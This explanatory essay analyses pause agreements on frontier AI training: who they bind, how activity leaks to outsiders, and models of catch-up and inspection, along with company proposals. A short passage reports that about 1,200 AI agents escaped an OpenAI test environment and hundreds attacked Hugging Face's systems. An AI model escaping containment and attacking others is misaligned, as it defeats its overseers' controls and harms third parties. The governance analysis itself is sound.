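# Scope and membership of pause agreements on frontier AI training

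## What a pause agreement has to define

A pause agreement on frontier AI training commits its members to stop or slow the training of the most capable AI systems, either for a fixed time or until they have met some condition. The members may be companies or states. Supporters mostly argue that researchers need time to learn how to keep each new generation of systems under control, and that developers racing one another do not give them that time. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic and writes on the subject in a personal capacity, distinguishes restraint by one developer alone from restraint by several together. A developer acting alone can slow down until its rivals have nearly caught up, so the time it gains is limited by its lead. It can also drop out of the race, but the remaining developers would still pose the danger it wanted to avoid.

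An agreement avoids this problem only if it covers the developers who matter. Its drafters must specify who those developers are and exactly what they must stop doing. Governments faced the same task when they restricted whaling, wildlife trade, high-seas fishing and ozone-depleting chemicals.

### Some technical terms

Frontier training means producing models that match or surpass the best that exist at the time. It requires compute, the processing power of large numbers of specialised chips, which is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes FLOP, the total number of calculations in a training run, from FLOPS, the number that a chip or cluster of chips can perform per second. It cites 10^25 FLOP for a run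 and 10^20 FLOPS for a cluster as typical figures in regulatory proposals. A cluster of that speed, working at full capacity, would complete a run of that size in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text and other data. Post-training is anything the developer then does to make the model more useful or capable, such as rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics problems. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so the developer cannot take it back. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Many observers believe that Chinese developers made much of their recent progress this way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, though several of those developers deny it.

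### Whom it binds and what it restricts

A pause agreement has to define its membership, meaning the companies or states it binds, and its scope, meaning the activities it restricts. An agreement can be broad in one and narrow in the other. Every AI developer in the world could promise not to start a training run above a certain size and still do as much post-training as they liked. An agreement between two companies to stop all AI research would not restrict any other developer.

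Drafters have four basic ways of defining coverage:

- A list of names: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sign, and no other company has any duties.
- A measurable criterion, such as compute or revenue: the pause applies to anyone who starts a training run above 10^25 FLOP.
- A territory: a country forbids frontier training in any data centre on its soil.
- Control of an input: chipmakers may sell advanced AI chips only to data centres that accept inspection.

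A list of named developers is simple to write but goes out of date quickly. In early June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model above 50 on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's composite of tests for AI models. By 17 July, Z.ai, xAI, Meta and Moonshot AI had joined them, bringing the total to six, according to Artificial Analysis's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). An agreement that named only the developers above 50 in early June would have missed four of the six by mid-July. Google was not among the six, though hardly anyone would leave it out of an agreement now.

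A criterion covers newcomers without anyone amending the agreement, and the European Union's AI Act already uses one. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so Al Ramiah and colleagues expect any fixed compute threshold to become obsolete before long. They would give a panel of experts the power to revise the threshold, and the panel would lower it when a model matches the previous best on a broad set of tests with less compute. They would not use tests for dangerous capabilities to trigger a pause, because such tests miss dangers that nobody anticipated.

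Lowering the threshold makes enforcement harder because it brings in more developers, including small ones that inspectors have to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that the search for hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

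Defining a pause by territory suits governments, which already have courts and licensing offices. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about restraint within a single country because, he argues, states already outlaw some kinds of weapons research and serious enforcement usually deters people. He worries that other governments may be less strict.

An agreement that controls chips can reach developers whom its drafters have never heard of, as long as they all need the same chips. This is plausible because the supply chain is narrow. Only ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Chips already sold are harder to control. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips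 to an owner but, in a survey limited to large sites, identified the buildings that house only 15% of them. Not all developers depend on the same suppliers, either. Gul (2026) reports in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model without Nvidia hardware.

### How the activity escapes

An outsider is any developer or state that an agreement does not bind. The simplest way for a pause to fail is for an outsider already developing AI to continue and catch up. Carlsmith roughly estimates how long this would take, using an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leaders stand still, an outsider with a tenth of their compute needs log2(10), or about 3.3, halvings to catch up, which takes a little over two years.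 An outsider with a hundredth of their compute needs about four and a half years. The 95% interval for the halving time runs from five to 14 months, so the two years could be anywhere from under a year and a half to nearly four. Carlsmith also expects progress in algorithms to slow during a pause, because there would be less work on capabilities and less compute for experiments, though AI systems that do research could speed it up.

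A new entrant may also begin the restricted activity after others have agreed to limit it. Entry can be fast. The electronics maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within 12 months they accounted for nearly a fifth of the volume on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Gul dates Meituan's entry to June 2026, and by the end of that month its model was in OpenRouter's top three. Neither company was responding to a pause. The reward for entering would presumably have been larger if the leading developers had paused.

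Members can move the work, or the staff who do it, to a place the agreement does not cover. Chinese developers recently got around American export controls on chips in a similar way, by renting computing capacity from data centres elsewhere in Asia, until the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on such rentals. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, then delayed its releases because it lacked chips. This suggests that regulators can narrow this route once they decide to.

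A developer can also get around a ceiling on the size of training runs without relocating, by putting its money into post-training or better algorithms. It can distil a strong existing model, and a rule that counts only the FLOP used to train the new model leaves out the computation used to train the teacher model. Carlsmith thinks algorithmic research is especially hard to police because it depends less on conspicuous buildings and rare machines, although researchers do need a good deal of compute for their experiments.

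### The leakage rate, and why a low one may not be enough

Leakage is restricted activity that moves to outsiders, or to unlisted substitutes, because of the restriction. The leakage rate is the increase in activity outside an agreement divided by the reduction inside it. Suppose the members of a pause cut their frontier training by 100 units and outsiders respond by adding 30. The leakage rate is 30%, and the net cut is 70 units. For a pollutant that mixes in the atmosphere, this would be a fairly good result, because the damage depends on total emissions.

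AI may be different, because the size of the largest outside project matters more than the total if the fear is that a single project will build a system nobody can control. Suppose outsiders have the same 30 units and a dangerous system requires 25. If the units are split evenly among thirty outsiders, none of them can build it, but if one outsider has all 30, it can, even though everyone else has given up their 70 units.

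A lower leakage rate only helps for a while. At 5% leakage, outsiders add five units, far short of the 25 required. But if the compute requirement halves every eight months, it falls to five units in about 19 months, and then one outsider with five units is enough. The leakage rate can even be zero while an outsider trains at 25 units, if it was already doing so before the pause, because the rate counts only added compute.

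Koopmanschap and Barten start from the strict principle that all capacity large enough to violate an agreement must come under its controls, wherever it is. Carlsmith would settle for less, because he thinks a large coalition of countries that controlled compute could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building a catastrophic system. He thinks those years would be the most valuable for safety research, and he is much more doubtful about pauses that last decades. The disagreement is partly about the purpose of a pause. If it is meant to postpone the danger while researchers work, members can tolerate an outsider with little compute for some time, but if it is meant to rule the danger out, they cannot tolerate any outsider with enough compute to cause it.

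### The open letter of 2023

The best-known call for a pause left most of these matters open. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. The letter called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

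Nine days after the letter, the institute narrowed its wording on membership. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described the call as addressed to "a very small pool of actors" able to train such models. The wording on scope was still imprecise. The FAQs changed "more powerful than GPT-4" to "larger than GPT-4" and suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some compute threshold, but gave no figure.

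They also claimed, without giving evidence, that six months was too short for others to catch up. The margin looks small, since Epoch AI later found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and by only four at the closest.

The letter was not binding, and no company paused. In *The Pause Letter*, a retrospective for the institute, Aguirre (2024) counted more than 30,000 signatures after a year and wrote that the AI companies had, if anything, sped up. The episode can't be used to test for leakage, because no company cut back on training that others could then have replaced.

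### Who is at the frontier at the end of 2026

Anyone drafting an agreement now would start with the United States and China. Gul describes the US frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. The Chinese developers are much harder to list. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun, Baichuan, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Meituan all have models, and Gul puts the number of companies with competitive ones in the dozens.

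How close the Chinese companies are depends on the measure used. Tom's Hardware gives late-November scores on the Intelligence Index. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from a Chinese technology news site, reports results from Arena, a platform where users vote between anonymous answers. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* scores models on work tasks from 44 occupations. The table shows each developer's best model.

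| Developer | Country | Intelligence Index | Arena, overall rank | GDPval-AA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 65 | 5 | 1866 |
| OpenAI | United States | second place (17 November) | outside top 10 | outside top 15 |
| Google | United States | between 47 and 65 | 1 | 1733 |
| Meta | United States | between 47 and 65 | 4 | 1857 |
| Moonshot AI | China | 47 | 22 | 1856 |
| Alibaba | China | at most 47 | 26 | 1809 |

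An agreement that covers "developers at the frontier" would have to specify how to measure the frontier, and the choice could decide whether any Chinese company is a member. China's Moonshot AI trails Anthropic by 18 points on the Intelligence Index. On the work tasks it trails by 10 points, but each score has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the two are effectively tied. OpenAI is second on the index but outside the top fifteen on the work tasks. A single measure can also change. Artificial Analysis recently revised how it calculates the index, and Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese models do slightly worse on the newly added tests.

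Developers based in the United States or China hold all fifteen of the top places on the work tasks. However, the chips they use may be in a third country, as with the rented data centres elsewhere in Asia.

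## What other developers do when the leaders stop

If the leading developers stop training, the developers behind them have a fixed level of capability to catch up to. But they also stop getting newer frontier models to distil and newer algorithms to copy or steal. Whether a pause draws outsiders into frontier training depends on which effect is larger, and the answer may differ between a company six months behind and one that has not started.

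### When it pays to enter

An outsider that cares only about its own gain should enter if

p × V > C

where V is the value of the prize, p is the outsider's chance of winning it, and C is the cost of trying. For a company, the prize might be the income from having the best model on the market. For a government it might be a military advantage.

A pause affects all three. V probably rises, because the winner would have a better model than any member of the agreement until the members resumed. p rises because the leaders have paused. C is harder to predict. An outsider can keep distilling models the leaders have already released, so reaching the old frontier may cost no more than before. To get past it, the outsider has to do research it would otherwise have taken from others.

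The following illustration uses invented numbers, in billions of dollars.

| Situation | Prize (V) | Chance (p) | p × V | Cost (C) | Enters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leaders keep training | 20 | 5% | 1.0 | 2 | No |
| The leaders stop for several years | 30 | 15% | 4.5 | 2 | Yes |
| They stop, and the outsider has to do research it used to copy | 30 | 15% | 4.5 | 5 | No |
| They stop for only six months | 30 | 6% | 1.8 | 2 | No |
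| They stop for years, and member countries refuse to buy from entrants | 10 | 15% | 1.5 | 2 | No |

With these numbers, a long pause draws the outsider in even if having less to copy doubles its costs. Its costs would have to rise above 4.5 to keep it out. A short pause attracts fewer new entrants but does little to stop an outsider that has already paid for its chips and staff and would have carried on anyway.

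This condition leaves out the danger that is the reason for pausing. Suppose entering adds a probability q of a catastrophe in which the outsider would lose L. The outsider then enters only if p × V − q × L > C. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar trade-off faced by two states, and assumes that racing to build superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If q is 15% in the second row of the table, the outsider stays out once it values the loss at more than about $17 billion. A government that expects the catastrophe to kill its population would put the loss far higher. A start-up cannot lose more than it is worth, so a small one might enter even if it believed the 15% figure.

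One of the four outcomes in Roussel and colleagues' model, called Subversion, is close to what critics of a pause fear. The frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard, which is less afraid and sees a small chance of overtaking, races. If both states fear a catastrophe enough, both pause out of self-interest. A smaller advantage for the winner also makes a joint pause easier to sustain. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present, but argue from polls and expert statements that it is growing. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

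### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The economist Li Gan has modelled an outsider that is already close behind. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a leading country and a follower whose progress has two sources:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The follower's own research speeds up as it gets more compute and as its models become good enough to help. The other term, diffusion, is knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, so the follower learns less from the leader as it catches up, and nothing once it has drawn level.

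Here is a simplified example, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. The leader is 60 points ahead on some scale of capability, and both countries are advancing by 10 points a month, so the lead is worth six months. Of the follower's 10 points, two come from its own research and eight from diffusion. Now the leader stops. If the follower kept up its speed it would arrive in six months, but by the time it has closed half the gap, diffusion gives it only four points a month, and near the end it has little more than the two points from its own research. The catch-up time is

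T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where u is diffusion divided by own research at the moment the leader stops. In the example u is 8/2 = 4 and δ is 8/60, or 0.133, so T is about 12 months. The follower covers the first half of the gap in under four months and needs more than eight for the rest.

These numbers are close to Gan's main case, where the follower starts six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, and catches a halted leader in 12 months. The lag and the catch-up time are inputs, which Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan worked backwards from them to the 81%, which nobody has measured. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, the simplified formula gives a diffusion share of 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. Gan says the calibration describes a scenario and does not estimate any country's capabilities.

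The follower's own resources greatly affect how quickly it catches up. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, even with no diffusion. It takes less than six months because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so the follower has more compute than the leader had when it made the same progress.

### Would an American slowdown also slow China?

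The 12-month figure comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which argues that the United States should slow its developers even if China does not follow. A slowdown would leave Chinese companies with weaker American models to distil, and worse algorithms and models to steal. The group estimates the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and ideas. If China were about to overtake it, the United States could speed up again. The group also notes that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined state. If they raced to build superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately, whereas a slower pace would give them time to improve their security.

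Gan's equation supports the claim that China would slow down, but even if China slowed considerably, the United States could still lose its lead during a long pause. In the 60-point example, the follower's speed has fallen by 80%, from 10 points a month to two, by the time it catches up.

How much a pause by the leading developers would slow Chinese developers depends on how much they rely on copying the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at how developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute might stay competitive. The gap is at least that large for some Chinese developers, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

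Such developers could try to invent better algorithms than the leaders, but testing algorithms takes compute, and the leaders can pay more for researchers. These developers can also copy ideas, sometimes quickly. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the structure of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers followed with their own within months, some using several times less training compute. However, the leaders copy ideas too. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which they presumably wouldn't do if they could copy most of what they needed.

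Distillation helps the followers most. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it lets them match a given level of performance with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The evidence is patchy. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of the method. Smaller student models also perform worse. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, while a model with 32 billion parameters that learned from it scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

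This supports what the AI Futures Project says about distillation, but it also suggests that Chinese developers do more of their own research than the follower in Gan's main case, which works at 13% of the leader's speed. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so 13% is the speed of a developer with only 1.7% of the leader's compute. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would work at about 32% of the leader's speed. Gan also tries followers at 27% and 42%, which catch a halted leader in 9.1 and 7.6 months. On these assumptions, the year of breathing room may be closer to eight or nine months.

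Measurements of the lag can't show how quickly followers would catch up if the leader stopped, because the lag can hold steady whether they copy the leader or do their own work. Epoch AI's average of seven months between American and Chinese models fits the AI Futures Project's range, and Epoch AI describes the lag of open models behind the frontier as "constant-ish". In Gan's model, a follower that gets 81% of its progress from diffusion and one that gets none can both stay exactly six months behind a moving leader. Once the leader stops, the first takes 12 months to catch up and the second takes six. No leading developer has yet stopped for long enough to show which case is closer to reality.

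How much an American pause would slow the Chinese developer Moonshot AI depends on how it built its model Kimi K3. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released K3, which rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Those benchmarks do not necessarily measure cyber capabilities, so Amodei may still have been right. How Moonshot built K3 is in dispute. If it relied heavily on the outputs of an American model, a pause would leave it without a newer one to learn from, but if it did most of the work itself, it could presumably carry on. Anthropic had accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling Claude, but that was before April, so the accusation does not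 establish where K3's abilities came from.

### Slowing down at home

The AI Futures Project offers four options for slowing American developers:

- A temporary pause. The government could, for example, require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers.
- Minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the companies must publish. That leaves 5% for making models more capable.
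- A delay on using new models for AI research. Companies could use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
- A limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with independent assessors making the estimates.

The group thinks the risk limit would be best if the government could run it competently. It would slow developers most in the late stages, when a mistake would be most dangerous and more capable AI could help with safety research.

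Gan tested these kinds of rules on the leading country while the follower raced. The table shows the probability of a global catastrophe. In the middle column, the danger from both countries ends as soon as either builds an AI system that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the right-hand column, each country remains a danger until it builds such a system itself.

| Rule in the leading country | Danger ends when either finishes | Danger lasts until both finish |
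|---|---|---|
| None, both race | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, compute moved to safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Delay on using new models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly limit on risk | 97% | 99% |

When Gan leaves the follower out, the limit on risk and the delay on new models cut the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 65% and 68% respectively. When the follower is racing, both rules make the world more dangerous than having no rule, at least in the middle column. They hold the leader back late, when its systems are already very capable, so the follower has time to catch up and there are two very dangerous projects where there might have been one. Fixed shares of compute do better because they spread the delay over the whole period.

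Gan and the AI Futures Project therefore disagree about when to go slowly. The disagreement is narrower than the table suggests, because the AI Futures Project accepts that spending time at lower levels of capability may be better if rivals can easily steal or distil the leader's models. A late slowdown is attractive if the follower is far behind or has little access to the leader's models, but neither is true of the follower Gan describes.

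The right-hand column is more worrying for anyone who wants one country to pause alone. A year's pause with safety research reduces the risk from 80% to 29% if the winner can make everyone safe, perhaps by using its AI to defend against the follower's. Otherwise the risk falls only from 99% to 94%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on what the leader can do after winning. The starting probability of 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages themselves.

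### Why an agreement between two countries may run out

Two countries that pause together can keep their relative positions, but each has to worry that the other will secretly resume. The leader is safe if it can discover a secret programme and restart before the follower catches up. In Gan's model, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of a joint pause, 8.6 months if it waited a year, and 5.7 months if it waited two. The time shrinks, even though the capability gap stays the same, because both countries keep installing chips during the pause.

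Inspectors have to work faster as the pause goes on, which costs money. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if there is no response in time, and 1.0 if it is caught in time. Let m be the average number of discoveries per month that inspectors would make if someone were cheating, and w the number of months they have. The chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating stops being worthwhile once m × w reaches ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383.

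Inspections at intensity m reduce each country's payoff by 27m. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056. At that intensity, inspectors need 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months, to deter cheating. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, inspections intense enough to deter cheating would reduce each country's payoff by more than it gains from the agreement.

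The 18.9-month limit depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, the countries can sustain the agreement through month 31.8, but if it costs twice as much, they cannot start one. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the limit falls to month 10.9. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and the countries cannot start an agreement unless monitoring is cheaper. Gan chose how much each country values survival and control without evidence, so 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

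If the follower cheats from the first day of Gan's 36-month pause and the leader waits until the pause ends, the follower passes the leader's frozen position, but the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6. The follower therefore gains from cheating only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

The model's explanation of why the agreement runs out is more robust than its estimate of when. In the model, only growing compute shortens the catch-up time during a pause, so the catch-up time would stay the same if the two countries also stopped adding chips. This is a reason for a long agreement to restrict the stock of chips as well as training, and a reason to worry about chips in countries that have not signed.

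### Rival companies without a government

Companies might also hold back without any treaty or law if they are frightened enough of a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when two profit-seeking firms would do this. Each firm can develop at any speed from zero to full speed, while safety advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the risk of disaster is a constant λ whenever the frontier is ahead of safety, there are three cases:

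- λ below (1 − g)(α − β): the firms race.
- λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α: they may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other.
- λ above (1 − g)α: they can keep pace with safety, and a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are at 0.5 and 1. Between them, two evenly matched firms would both prefer to go slowly, but a firm that slows down alone falls behind a rival that keeps racing. An agreement could help most in this range, since it only has to change what the firms expect of each other.

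Secrecy makes restraint harder. If firms see each other's models only at release, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds, and at intermediate levels of risk restraint survives only if this delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. In their earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops can never restart, and both firms may race until disaster strikes if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped.

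In the model with adjustable speeds, the trailing firm does not slow down when the leader does. It races until it catches up, and then both keep pace with safety. So a rival can catch up without ending a pause, provided it then has as much to lose as the leader. But the model always has two firms, and development costs them nothing, so neither has to decide whether entering is worth the cost. A real newcomer with hardly any profits would also have less to lose in a disaster than the established firms. Economists have studied newcomers more directly in high-seas fisheries, where more countries can start fishing after others have cut their catch.

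Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, varies the number of competing labs but does not let them choose whether to enter. Gan asks how much danger a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. If all the labs decided together, a cut of 0.25% a month in the cumulative hazard would be enough. A lab deciding alone would require a much larger cut, because it counts only its own share of the danger and may lose the market to a faster rival.

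| Racing labs | Hazard cut needed to accept a month's delay | Share of compute for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |

These figures are for a fixed amount of danger divided among the labs. If each additional lab adds its own danger instead, each lab may put less into research as the number of labs grows, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five labs.

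When one of three labs slows down alone, the other two also slow down, but by less. If the first lab cuts capability research to 0.06% of its compute, the share that would be best for all three together, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. They do so because each is now more likely to win and therefore has more to lose in a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction if the same limit applied to all three.

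How other labs respond when one slows down depends on the size of the prize. If one of N equal labs cuts back slightly, the others slow down only if the winner's prize is more than N(N − 2) times what every surviving lab keeps regardless of who wins. That threshold is three times with three labs and eight times with four. Below it, the others speed up. One lab's restraint is therefore more likely to make its rivals speed up when there are more labs, and a pause that attracts new entrants would add to their number.

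## Agreements that name the companies: the 2026 slowdown proposals and the White House Accord

If one lab's restraint can make its rivals speed up, an obvious remedy is to get the rivals to sign the same agreement. AI companies have made joint promises before. In May 2024, sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, along with Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Z.ai of China. Each company promised to publish a framework stating which risks it would regard as intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

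This amounts to a promise to pause, but each company makes it separately, chooses its own threshold, and decides for itself whether a model has crossed it. When one company stops, the others have no duty to do anything. Other developers could join simply by signing, and four later did, including Nvidia and MiniMax but not DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. Signing required little of a company, which probably helps explain why so many signed.

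### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, had already proposed a stricter scheme. Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities and stop work on any model that failed. The other developers would learn of the failure and stop work on similar models. They would all resume once they had investigated the capability and met agreed safety thresholds.

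The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in what obliges a developer to stop.

| Version | Who has to pause | How another developer joins |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, though the public may press developers to | By deciding to pause |
| Pausing agreement | The developers that signed it | By signing |
| Mutual auditor | Developers that hired the same auditor and accepted its terms | By hiring that auditor |
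| Legal requirement | Every developer that meets the law's definition | Automatically, on meeting the definition |

In the second and third versions, a developer is more likely to have to stop than it would be alone. Suppose five developers join, and each has a 10% chance of failing a test in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one developer fails is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Joining therefore raises a developer's chance of a pause from 10% to as much as 41%, depending on how many of the failures involve models similar to its own. A sixth developer that stays out can keep working on a model with the same dangerous capability, because nobody has tested its model and it hasn't agreed to stop. Developers have more reason to join if their strongest rivals already have, so the scheme is hard to start.

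### Anthropic's offer to stop if others do

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. It had pledged to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Semafor reported, it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic may seldom have such a lead. In November Amodei wrote that the American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The condition also makes a pause less likely in a close race, when developers are under the most pressure to cut corners. The argument for the condition is that a lab that stops in a close race soon falls behind while the others continue.

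In June Anthropic added an offer to stop together with others. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to design their own successors. The essay said that if there were a way to verify that competitors had stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers "at or near the frontier" did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out how unusual it is for a company at the top of its market to be prepared to stop developing its most profitable products if its competitors verifiably stop too.

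The competitors "at or near the frontier" could be only OpenAI and Google, or they could also include Moonshot AI, which is well behind Anthropic on the Intelligence Index but level with it on Artificial Analysis's work tasks. On the narrow reading, Anthropic could pause while Moonshot kept training, and according to the essay, everyone may be less safe if the least cautious developers catch up. On the broad reading, any one of perhaps a dozen companies could prevent the pause by refusing.

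The essay describes a meaningful pause as one by "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries", which rules out an agreement among American companies alone. It gives no compute or revenue figure for "well-resourced", so it is unclear whether a company like Meituan, which released its first competitive model that same month, would qualify.

Anthropic also acknowledged that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates, but its offer specifies none of these. Even if every rival stopped, nobody could hold Anthropic to the offer, because "we expect that we would" is a prediction about its own behaviour.

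### Amodei's three steps

In July, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). The same month, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Amodei cited the attack in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* as evidence that existing safeguards were insufficient.

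He proposed three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out. Each covers a different group.

- Each frontier company gives independent evaluators permanent access to its systems, much like that of an employee. They check whether it follows its own safety practices and report incidents.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
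- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

A company can take the first step alone. Anthropic committed to it at once, and in October it agreed to assessments by METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI systems. The second step needs an agreement between competitors. The law firm Holland & Knight suggests that under such an agreement, a developer whose model shows a certain capability, such as breaking into software at a given success rate, might have to pass specified safety checks before continuing. Amodei also raised the possibility of limiting the compute used in training, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI.

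The second step deliberately excludes Chinese developers. To address leakage, Amodei proposes holding them back with restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. If these measures worked, companies in democracies could slow down without losing their lead. How much they could slow down depends on how far the restrictions hold back Chinese developers.

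None of the three steps requires anyone to halt training. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He cited the benefits of AI, his belief that companies can build it safely, and the danger of authoritarian states building it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

### A waiting period of 60 to 90 days

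The November essay recommended a delay of 60 to 90 days, but this is narrower than a pause between generations of models. During the delay, a developer could not use a new frontier model to make future frontier models more capable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. The developer could still train another model with the help of older ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself, which Amodei said it might lengthen.

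The difference could be large. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 90 days. With no waiting period, each model can help build its successor for the full 90 days. A 14-day wait reduces that to 76 days, and a 60-day wait reduces it to 30. With a 90-day wait, a model cannot help build its immediate successor.

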